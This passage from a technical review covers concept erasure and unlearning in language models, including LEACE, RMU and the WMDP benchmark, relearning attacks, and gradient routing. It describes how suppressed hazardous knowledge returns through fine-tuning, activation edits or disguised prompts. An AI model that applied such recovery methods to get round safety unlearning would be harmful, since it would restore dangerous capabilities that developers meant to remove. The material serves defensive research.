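When the concept returned in DistilBERT, some of it had moved to an earlier layer. The last layer's share of the neurons most associated with place names fell from 22% to 9%, while the fourth layer's rose from 14% to 20%. Neurons that took on the concept had often responded to something similar before. One that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus" as well. Lo and colleagues warn that the link between a neuron's old and new concepts is loose. If the link holds up, removing a concept but leaving closely related ones in place would make it easier to rebuild in later training.

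An editor can look for dormant backups before releasing a model because they are already in its weights. No search of those weights can rule out relearning, which depends on what somebody trains the model on later.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Linear algebra offers a more exact kind of deletion. *LEACE* (2023) treats a concept as a label, such as whether a biography describes a man or a woman. It shows that an activation vector is useless for predicting the label with a linear classifier if and only if the average vector is the same for every value of the label.

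If all the groups share one average vector, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, provided the loss is convex, as it normally is in training. A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average vector, so here its average output is the same for every group. With a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least as large as the loss at the group's average output. Guessing that shared output every time therefore gives a loss no higher than the classifier's.

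Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE uses the one that changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − μ)

μ is the overall average. *W* rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, *P* picks out the directions that vary with the label, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a label with two values, the method removes a single direction.

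Suppose each vector has two numbers that average zero, and only the first differs on average between men and women. Setting the first number to zero would erase the label, but LEACE instead replaces it with the best linear prediction from the second. If the first is typically half the second, (3, 2) becomes (1, 2) instead of (0, 2). The second number has the same average for men and women, so the replacement does too, and the vector keeps more of its original content.

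After LEACE edited BERT's representations of biographies, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the profession classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting that classifier to the edited vectors raised the gap to 0.158.

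*LEACE* also reports a test of whether language models use information about parts of speech. The researchers erased this information from the input to every layer, from first to last, because a change in one layer alters what later layers produce. In the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing a random subspace of the same size left the error at 0.69, so the damage came from what the researchers erased rather than from erasure itself. Kapelko's experiment lacks this kind of control. An earlier method that also equalises the averages raised the error to 3.24, so the amount of damage depends on the eraser as well as the concept.

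The guarantee doesn't cover non-linear readers, such as the neurons in a transformer's MLPs. Suppose an activation is 1 or −1, equally often, when a concept is present, and 0 when it is absent. The average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE changes nothing, but a reader that takes the absolute value can still identify the concept perfectly. Two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Even the linear rule "present if *x* is above ½" is right 75% of the time if the concept is present half the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers convex losses but not accuracy.

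### Concepts that occur together

Even for linear readers, erasing a concept across a whole population can be the wrong goal. In an example from *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a hospital shares vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but wants to hide which patients have a chest tube. Doctors often treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so the two are strongly associated. The hospital could try to hide every linear sign of the tube, or to hide what the vectors reveal about the tube beyond what the diagnosis reveals. He, Li and colleagues prove that no transformation can achieve both goals and keep the diagnosis linearly readable.

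Take any linear score, with an average of *m*₁ for patients with a collapsed lung and *m*₀ for the others, and suppose that having a tube makes no difference to either average. If a share π₁ of patients with tubes have a collapsed lung, and a share π₀ of those without, the average scores of the two tube groups differ by

(π₁ − π₀)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)

With shares of 80% and 30%, the difference is half the diagnostic signal. To hide the tube across all patients, the eraser must reduce this difference to zero. It can only do so by removing the diagnostic signal or by letting the tube make a difference among patients with the same diagnosis.

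LEACE left information of the second kind in the X-ray vectors and in all four image models that He and colleagues tested on 85 pairs of facial attributes. Their alternative, which equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis, recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE. It left little or no more information about tubes among patients with the same diagnosis than LEACE did. The theorem probably also helps to explain the result for the biographies, because the gender gap there compares women and men within a profession, whereas LEACE equalises only their overall averages.

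This limit comes from how often the two things occur together in the data, so it would apply even if the network represented them by directions at right angles, with no overlap.

### A claimed impossibility

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, claim a much stronger limit. Their theorem starts with an activation vector *X* that has a finite second moment (its squared length has a finite average) and a label *Z* that is statistically dependent on it. It considers every function *r*, linear or not, that makes *r*(*X*) independent of *Z*, and measures the damage by a mean squared distance, which in its simplest form is

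*J*(*r*) = *E*‖*r*(*X*) − *X*‖²

If the theorem were true, every non-constant function that perfectly erases a concept would do more damage than replacing all vectors with their overall average, which destroys everything they encode.

The theorem is false as stated. Let *X* consist of two numbers that are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, the first set by the concept and the second by a coin toss. Replacing every vector with the average, (0, 0), gives *J* = 2. Setting only the first number to zero gives *J* = 1, erases the concept completely and keeps the coin toss. The proof wrongly infers that *r*(*X*) is constant for each value of *Z* from the fact that the two are independent. Independence means only that *r*(*X*) has the same distribution for every value of *Z*, and it can still vary.

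The experiments in the same paper don't depend on the theorem. Yang and colleagues found that disguised harmful requests often got past models trained with linear interventions, as one would expect if some of the information about harm is non-linear.

Under different assumptions, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that perfect erasure is possible. The proof assumes that the representation and the concept each take finitely many values, that the representation takes more values than the concept, and that each representation occurs with only one value of the concept. The eraser takes only the representation as input. Its output can then keep at most *H*(*X*|*A*) of the information in the representation *X*, which is the uncertainty about *X* that remains once the concept *A* is known. For example, eight equally common representations, four for each of two concept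 values, carry 3 bits. An eraser can merge each representation from the first group with one from the second, which leaves four outputs that carry 2 bits and reveal nothing about the concept.

The upper limit can't always be reached, and the result doesn't cover whether the rest of a network could use the merged outputs. The obstacle in a real network is probably practical. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every non-linear reader without destroying other information is intractable unless someone knows in detail how the data was generated.

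### Erasing one attribute and sparing others

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, July 2026) came much closer to non-linear erasure in practice. Its method trains a small neural network as a probe for the unwanted concept. For each activation vector, it finds the direction of change that would most affect the probe's prediction. It keeps only the part of that direction along which similar natural activations vary, moves the vector a short way along it, and repeats, training a new probe every eight rounds. The idea is that natural activations occupy a small, structured part of the space, so edits that stay inside it should do less harm to other concepts. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a step that reduces differences in how the two groups' vectors are spread.

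Avitan and colleagues tested concept erasure on 119 combinations of models and concepts. The 39 involving text covered sycophancy, gender and safety in 13 language models. After LEACE, a newly trained non-linear probe was still about 19 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The researchers allowed MANCE++ to lower accuracy by at most three points on a second concept they wanted to keep, such as profession when they erased gender. It stayed within that limit in 37 of the 39 cases, and in 32 of those the probe's accuracy was within half a point of the guessing baseline. A version that could move vectors in any direction met the limit in only 30 cases and got that close to the baseline in 11.

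Concepts closely related to the erased one were harder to leave intact. In tests on face images, the researchers erased each of 40 attributes and checked the effect on five others. MANCE++ met the three-point limit for all 40 attributes when the five others were those least correlated with the target. It met the limit for 34 when they were the most correlated, as wearing lipstick is with being labelled male or female. With a one-point limit, the numbers were 39 and 19.

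The results depend on one probe design, and a different one might recover more. They also cover only the concepts that the researchers chose to check. A probe can't show whether the model itself has stopped using the concept. Testing that would require putting the edited vectors back into the model and observing what it does. To find out whether the concept returns, researchers would have to train the model further on text that doesn't teach it, then check again.

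## Unlearning dangerous or private knowledge

Unlearning usually has a broader goal than erasing one label from a set of activations. It may have to remove everything a model knows about a person or about building biological weapons. Researchers have often trained language models further after unlearning to see whether the lost knowledge returns.

An unlearning method uses a forget set, which represents the knowledge to remove, and normally also a retain set, which is text that represents what the model should keep. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) lists four requirements for unlearning: the model's answers about the forgotten material should change, they should also change when the questions are paraphrased, its other answers should stay similar, and the process should take less computation than retraining. A method could meet all four and still leave the information in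 the model's weights.

With private data, the developer often knows exactly which text to forget, but dangerous knowledge is harder to specify.

### A test of dangerous knowledge

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built a test for the second case, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Experts wrote four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. A public list of truly dangerous facts would help attackers, so they asked about precursors, neighbours and components of those facts. The conference version has 3,668 questions, which *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) breaks down as about 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

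A good unlearning method should lower a model's WMDP score to about 25%, the score expected from guessing, without changing its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

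### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Training normally raises log π(*x*), where π(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to a text *x*. Gradient ascent lowers it for the forget set by minimising

*L*(GA) = average of log π(*x*)

This loss has no minimum. Cutting a text's probability from one in a million to one in two million reduces the loss by as much as cutting it from 80% to 40%. Training therefore keeps changing the model long after it has stopped producing the text, which can ruin its other abilities. A common remedy, gradient difference, adds a second term that preserves the model's behaviour on the retain set.

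Negative preference optimisation (NPO) eases off as it succeeds. It adapts a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, but it uses only the worse ones, which here are the texts to forget. If *r* is a text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, the loss is

*L*(NPO) = average of (2/β) log(1 + *r*^β)

which approaches zero as *r* does. Its gradient is the same as gradient ascent's, multiplied by 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β). This factor is 1 at the start. With β = 0.5, it falls to about 0.18 once the text has become a hundred times less likely.

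Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps both answers. The better one is some version of "I don't know", and the worse one is the model's old answer:

*L*(DPO) = average of −(1/β) log σ(β(log *r*(new) − log *r*(old)))

Here σ is the same function as in the truth probes. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so training can lower it just by making the model output "I don't know".

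Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP, works on activations instead of answers. It starts by choosing a random vector *u* of length 1, which then stays fixed. If *h* is the current activation vector at a token in a chosen layer, and *h*₀ is the original model's vector there, the loss is

*L*(RMU) = average of ‖*h* − *cu*‖² on the forget set + α × average of ‖*h* − *h*₀‖² on the retain set

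The number *c* sets how large the new activations should be, and α sets how much weight the retained text gets. Li and colleagues found they needed to train only the chosen layer and the two before it. After training, passages about dangerous biology all produce nearly the same large, meaningless vector, which later layers can't use. Those later layers keep their original weights, so they would respond normally to the right input.

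### The 2024 results

The table shows scores before and after RMU, in percent. They are now mainly of historical interest, since all three models are long superseded.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

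The overall drop in MMLU was small, but losses were larger in subjects close to the targeted knowledge. Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of what it knew about introductory virology and computer security. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia, so the training did not separate dangerous biology from ordinary virology. Li and colleagues had also collected biology papers for the retain set, but RMU worked better without them, because training on closely related text tends to reteach the forgotten material.

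Two tests suggested that the knowledge was gone. Linear probes trained on the unlearned models' activations picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for adversarial prompts, which quickly got answers out of the original Yi-34B, got gibberish from the unlearned version. But the search covered only one question from each field, and linear probes miss any knowledge that can only be read out non-linearly. Li and colleagues noted that changing three layers might hide knowledge more than remove it.

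### Concept vectors that survive unlearning

One way to check is to look at the weights. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and multiplying that vector by the model's output matrix shows which words it promotes. One such vector in Llama 2 promotes "Harry", "Hog", "wand" and "magic".

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, used such vectors to build the ConceptVectors benchmark. They searched the 352,256 MLP vectors in each of two models, using GPT-4 to find those with a clear theme, and then reviewed the best candidates by hand. They added random noise to each candidate and kept it only if the noise changed the model's answers about its concept but not about five other concepts. This left 285 concepts, 105 in LLaMA2-7B-chat and 180 in OLMo-7B. These details and figures come from the 2024 preprint, *Intrinsic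 Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*.

They then unlearned each concept with several methods and compared the vectors before and after. They also damaged the concept's vector directly, by adding noise to it and then applying gradient ascent to that vector alone. The table gives some results for LLaMA. The first column of figures measures the overlap between the 200 words that the vector promotes most strongly and the original 200. The other two measure how closely the wording of the model's answers matches that of its original answers. All three run from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change.

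| Method | Promoted words | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| MEMIT, adapted to remove facts | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Direct damage to the vector | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

Gradient difference, DPO and NPO changed the model's answers drastically but left the concept vectors almost unchanged. MEMIT, which edits many facts at once, changed the vectors somewhat more. Hong and colleagues conclude that existing methods mostly suppress the use of a concept, whereas damaging the concept vectors themselves removes the knowledge.

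There is strong evidence that local edits can suppress knowledge, but mixed evidence that they remove it. Changing a single vector, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, roughly halved how closely its answers about the concept matched the originals. Damaging another concept's vector hardly changed those answers, so the concept's own vector clearly matters. But answers about other concepts changed almost as much (a match score of 0.534, against 0.462 for the target concept), and the score also falls when a correct answer is worded differently.

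A second experiment on LLaMA gave a cleaner result. It used ten concepts chosen to overlap as little as possible. Direct damage could keep the match for the other concepts at 0.7 to 0.8, while adversarial prompts recovered almost nothing about the target (at most 0.05). However, the benchmark includes only concepts for which the researchers found a dedicated vector, so it doesn't show how often a model stores a concept this way.

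Hong and colleagues also measured how active the vectors were. On ordinary questions about the ten concepts, the average activation was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO. Some adversarial prompts raised the averages in the two unlearned models to as much as 3.14 and 2.16, respectively. Unlearning had thus changed what triggers a concept's vector but not what the vector does once active. The same prompts raised activation by about as much in the original model, so they seem to strengthen the concept generally rather than specifically reverse the unlearning.

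### Unlearning in the right place and the wrong place

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether unlearning works better when it changes only the weights where the knowledge seems to be stored, an obvious remedy if unlearning otherwise leaves that knowledge in place. The experiments used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. Three published methods each picked the 10% of MLP vectors that seemed most relevant to the fictitious authors to be forgotten. Unlearning in a random 10% balanced forgetting and retention better than unlearning in any of these selections.

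The published methods might simply have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues created models in which they knew the right ones:

1. They trained a model on 90% of the questions, changing any of its weights.
2. They chose a random 10% of the MLP vectors and trained only those on the remaining questions.
3. They then made the model unlearn the questions from step 2, in one version by changing only the vectors that had learned them and in another by changing only a different random 10%.

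They scored the result by varying the strength of the unlearning and calculating the area under a curve of retention against forgetting, where an area of 1 is ideal. With NPO, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.619 when they changed the right vectors and 0.625 when they changed the wrong ones. OLMo 2 scored 0.639 and 0.638. They repeated the comparison with DPO, RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent, and found no significant difference in either model (all *p*-values above 0.3).

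They also tried the more direct target of matching each MLP's output to that of the model from step 1, which had never seen the forgotten questions. Changing the wrong vectors achieved this about as well as changing the right ones. Work on editing single facts had similarly found that an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't seem to hold the fact.

The result casts doubt on the main reason for localised unlearning, which is that it should make a model forget more with less damage to the model. It also shows that the scores are not reliable evidence that knowledge has been removed. When Lee and colleagues changed the wrong vectors, every weight in which the model had learned the target answers was left unchanged. That edit can only have suppressed the knowledge, yet it scored as well as the edit that could have removed it.

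Editing the right location might still affect whether the forgetting lasts. Boglioni and colleagues tested this with invented people's email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters so that each group's details changed only the weights assigned to it, then made the models unlearn the details of three groups.

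None of the published methods tested found the right weights. The best was SimNPO, a version of NPO that needs no reference model. Given two weights in the smaller model, only one of which stored the forgotten email addresses, SimNPO singled out the right one 51.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. A simple gradient-difference method that was given the location of the addresses did so 91.5% of the time.

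After further training on other people's details, models treated with this informed method leaked the fewest forgotten email addresses. SimNPO did equally well on phone numbers and licences, and one method that had leaked many email addresses leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. Boglioni and colleagues take the results as evidence that precise unlearning lasts longer. The main comparison lacks a control that applies the same gradient-difference method to the wrong weights, so some of the benefit could come from the method rather than the choice of weights.

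How researchers define the right location may also matter. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) found that certain localised edits disrupted a model's hidden knowledge more than any alternative and resisted attacks better. The 2024 version of *Mechanistic Unlearning* distinguishes the MLPs that look up a fact from the later components that extract the answer. Guo and colleagues expected edits to the lookup to be more robust, because an edit to the later components leaves the fact in the residual stream, where other components might still use it.

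### How much knowledge returns

Retraining a model on the facts it unlearned may teach them again, which was a weakness of Kapelko's experiment. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They make a model unlearn two groups of facts that can't be inferred from each other, such as the dates of different historical events. They then retrain it on one group and test it on the other. If unlearning had removed the second group, retraining on the first would not bring it back.

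Their measure is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts that the models had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% in every test. The rate can't fall to zero on four-choice questions, because random guessing gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a model answering at random would have a recovery rate of 42%, and a rate of 88% would mean that about four-fifths of the original accuracy above chance had returned. Most of the unlearned facts came back even when the unlearning was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retained material to 25%.

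Studies disagree about whether training on unrelated text also restores unlearned knowledge. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that gradient ascent cut a model's accuracy on the forgotten material from 78.9% to zero. Retraining on that material brought accuracy back to 78.2%, while retraining on unrelated text restored almost nothing. *BLUR* (2025), which tested gradient ascent, NPO and a third method, found that even loosely related text restored some of the old answers, and more relevant text restored more.

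RMU appears especially fragile. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which very little unrelated training restored most of a model's hazardous abilities. In another experiment, researchers changed the model's activations but not its weights, and accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

The way RMU works probably explains much of this. The post *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* reports that RMU adds a large junk signal to the residual stream, and that removing it restored much of the knowledge. A deeper effect kept some of the knowledge out of reach even then. If most of the damage comes from one added signal, any training that weakens the signal will bring knowledge back, whatever the training text is about.

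### Methods that resist relearning

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They recorded the MLP activations of Llama 3.1 8B on the forget set and split them into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning mainly changed the few dominant components that account for most of the variation, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. The changes to minor components were smaller but more resistant to relearning.

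Using a simplified linear model of training, Xiao and colleagues estimate how much of the change along component *k* relearning will reverse:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−*c*σₖ²*T*)

Here σₖ² is the variance along the component, *T* is the number of training steps and *c* is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. When relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it will have reversed only about 2% along the second.

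Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) therefore removes the direction of the average activation and the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. The paper combines MCU with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the weight updates, and with two losses. One is RMU's loss, and the other, MLP Breaking, pushes each MLP's output towards a right angle with its original output.

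They then applied Deeb and Roger's test. The table gives percentage scores on the WMDP biology questions, where the original model scored 64.0, and on MMLU, where it scored 65.1.

| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2 | 39.5 | 63.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
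| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

With the last combination, the model was still close to chance after relearning and had lost almost none of its general knowledge. On the cybersecurity questions, the same combination ended at 31.6%, compared with 57.6% for the original model. With MLP Breaking, most of the improvement came from CIR, but MCU helped in both fields. When Xiao and colleagues subtracted random directions instead of the dominant ones, the results after relearning were about the same as with CIR alone, so the choice of directions matters.

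In November 2026, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reported a similar success with BECON, tested on Zephyr-7B. After NPO alone, a little relearning raised accuracy on WMDP biology from 26% to 51%, and a larger set of examples raised it to 63%, about where Li and colleagues found the original model. With BECON added, accuracy stayed at 26% after a little relearning and reached 36% with the larger set. The test retrained the model on samples from the forget set, so some of the rise may be new learning. That makes BECON's resistance more impressive, but the test a less exact measure of how much knowledge had survived unlearning.

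A model could also resist relearning because it had become hard to train on anything, which would make it much less useful. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) checked for this. Adding its method, Update-Matched Unlearning, to RMU reduced recovery of the unlearned knowledge after both harmful and harmless fine-tuning. The model also learned an unrelated task, sorting news articles, better than it did after RMU alone.

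Another approach, sharpness-aware minimisation, trains the model so that small changes to the weights can't easily undo the unlearning. The 2026 survey reports that combining it with NPO is as robust as a method that needs much more computation. Xiao and colleagues found its benefits inconsistent.

The best of these methods are far more robust than those of 2024, but researchers have tested them only against limited amounts of training. Xiao and colleagues' formula implies that changes to minor components would eventually reverse too, although they argue that the training signals along those components largely cancel out. They also did not test MCU against adversarial prompts or against storing the weights at lower precision.

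### Removal or reliable suppression

Researchers disagree about whether unlearning must remove the information from the weights. Xiao and colleagues say an ideal method would leave almost no information about the forget set in the weights. Boglioni and colleagues also want the knowledge erased from the weights. The case for erasing it is clearly strong when a developer publishes the weights.

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, make the case for suppression when a company keeps the weights and serves the model through an interface. When developers can't trace an unwanted ability to particular training documents, they can still make the unwanted outputs unlikely and change everything else as little as possible. McKinney and colleagues write this as maximising

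*F*(θ) − γ × (average change in predictions on the retain set)

where *F* is the model's loss on the forget set, θ stands for the weights and γ sets the balance between the two aims. Their method, K-FADE, takes a few steps of the form

θ(new) = θ + η*G*⁻¹∇*F*

The gradient ∇*F* alone would give ordinary gradient ascent, and η sets the step size. The matrix *G* measures how sensitive the model's predictions on the retain set are to each change in the weights, so multiplying by its inverse directs the step towards changes that barely affect those predictions. *C*⁻¹ plays a similar role in ROME, the method that rewrites one fact.

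Further training weakens K-FADE's effect too, but McKinney and colleagues found that adding the stored update to the weights again often restored the effect. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could therefore easily reapply the update after each customer's training. This makes relearning much less of a threat, but only while the company controls the weights.

Li and colleagues also designed RMU mainly for models behind an interface. They suggest that a company could serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists and security researchers. This plan depends on controlling access to the original, which would still contain the dangerous knowledge. Even behind an interface, suppression has to withstand clever prompts. Unlearning may also give attackers a hint, since Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*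 that it leaves detectable traces in a model's behaviour and internal activity.

Suppression is a poor fit for privacy. If someone asks a company to delete their address, suppressing it doesn't meet the request, because the model still contains the address even if it rarely reveals it. For this reason, McKinney and colleagues don't intend their method for cases where people withdraw their own data.

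Removal is hard even to define for dangerous knowledge, because a model that understands biology well may be able to infer some of what was removed. Deeb and Roger's test suits facts that can't be inferred from general knowledge, such as a person's address. If a model passes the test, those facts are at least much harder to recover from it.

Boglioni and colleagues suggest that, for sensitive data, it may be better to confine what a model memorises to chosen weights during training than to search for it afterwards.

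## Training a network so that one concept can be removed

Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining knowledge during training. A developer decides in advance which part of the network will learn a subject, and later deletes that part. The edit is then trivial, because the difficult work is done during training.

### Gradient routing

Training works out how to change each weight by backpropagation, which computes gradients backwards from the output. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, put a multiplier on each connection in this backward pass. If *g*(*u*) is the gradient at a component *u*, the gradient at an earlier component *v* becomes

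*g*(*v*) = Σ α(*v*, *u*) × *g*(*u*) × ∂*u*/∂*v*

where the sum covers every *u* that takes *v* as input. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training. Setting one to 0 for a particular training example stops that example from changing any weights through that connection. The whole network still takes part in predicting the example, but only part of it learns from it.

Suppose a network's output is the sum of two weights, *a* + *b*, which both start at 0, and the correct output for examples about viruses is 1. Ordinary training raises both weights to ½, so deleting *b* removes only half of what the network learned. If training on virus examples can change only *b*, then *b* rises to 1 while *a* stays at 0, and deleting *b* removes everything the network learned from those examples.

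The method can still remove most of an association when some labels are missing. Suppose four in five virus examples are labeled and change only *b*, while the rest change both weights. Then *b* moves at every step and *a* at one step in five, so *b* ends at 5/6 and *a* at 1/6. Deleting *b* leaves a sixth of the association. If a developer instead used the same labels to discard examples, and trained for long enough on the unlabeled virus examples, the network would output the full 1.

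Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Because *b* already predicts most of what an unlabelled example requires, little error remains for *a* to learn from. Absorption only occurs if *b* is active on unlabelled examples. It was absent in DEMix, an older design in which only one module per layer runs at a time.

In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next word was "California", the model could learn only through one chosen entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, adding a number to that entry made the model write about California. But the entry had also become associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not routed those words there. This spread is useful for removing a whole subject from a few labels, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to remove California and keep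 Oregon.

A test on virology had a similar side effect. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 words, including "virus", "DNA" and "cell", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about dangerous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The removal became selective only after a little repair training on web text. The researchers then retrained the model on two passages of dangerous biology, after which the loss was 0.18 above its original level on that subject and 0.03 above it on web text. Retraining on two passages is a very weak attack, so this result provides little evidence about how well the removal would last.

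### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserved some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and sorted the training text into three groups.

| Training text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | on | reserved weights only |
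| Labelled as other material | set to zero | all other weights |
| Unlabelled | on | all weights |

The second rule trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights, which should limit the damage when the developer deletes them.

In the paper's most realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and treated biology, 3.7% of the text, as the subject to remove. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. After the reserved parts were deleted, the first model was worse at predicting biology than both comparison models, but it kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the model trained without them. Its general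 performance matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation.

They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything. They included RMU in this test, the unlearning method that replaces activations with a junk signal.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
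| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking had slightly harmed general performance, and a model that is worse in general takes longer to catch up. To control for this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general loss matched the masked model's. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the masked model recovered like the model trained without biology articles. The removal is therefore about as durable as filtering, and far more durable than RMU.

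They measured the effect of missing labels on a smaller model, with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. When they left 20% of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabelled, the model after deletion predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell as they increased the model from 8 to 64 million parameters. However, Spanish and English share few words, so they are much easier to keep apart than virology and the rest of biology.

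### Modules that a developer can switch off

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small extra MLP for each subject to every layer. They trained models with 800 million parameters on general text and text about four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Since each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run gives 16 possible models.

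Roland and colleagues score a model by the share of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same loss. When all the training data was labeled, GRAM did about as well as training a separate filtered model for each combination they tested. So did a simpler method, which trains the main network without the special subjects and then adds a LoRA adapter for each. When only half of the data was labeled, GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects that should have been missing, where lower is better, while filtering and the adapters both scored 0.85. Absorption probably explains the gap, though Roland and colleagues haven't tested this directly.

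They also trained models with up to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the worse it did on the deleted subjects compared with an ordinary model, while it did about as well on the rest. Their relearning test used only about half a million tokens, though, so it was a much weaker attack than the one in the Wikipedia experiment. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the work for general readers, adds that none of the company's Claude models uses GRAM.

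### Reserving a direction for red

Gradient routing controls which weights learn a subject. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, instead control which direction represents a concept. They tested the idea on a tiny autoencoder, a network that encodes its input as a short vector and then reconstructs the input from it. Here the input is a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, and the vector *z* has four or five numbers and length 1. Training minimises

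reconstruction error + λ₁ × average of (*zᵢ* · *zⱼ*)¹⁰⁰ + λ₂ × (1 − *z* · *v*)

The middle term pushes two colours apart if their vectors nearly coincide. Otherwise it has almost no effect, since even a similarity of 0.9 contributes less than 0.00003. The last term applies only to examples labelled "red" and pulls them towards a direction *v* chosen in advance, such as (1, 0, 0, 0). About 83 labels among 96,064 training samples were enough.

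When the researchers removed the component along *v* during a run, red came out as dark grey and the other test colours stayed the same. But when they permanently zeroed the weights for that dimension, they destroyed both red and its opposite, cyan, evidently because the network had used the same dimension for both. In a second design, they added training terms that push every colour away from the dimension, so that only the pull from the red labels could place a colour there. Deleting the dimension then raised the error for red to 0.34, about what a random colour would give, and left cyan intact.

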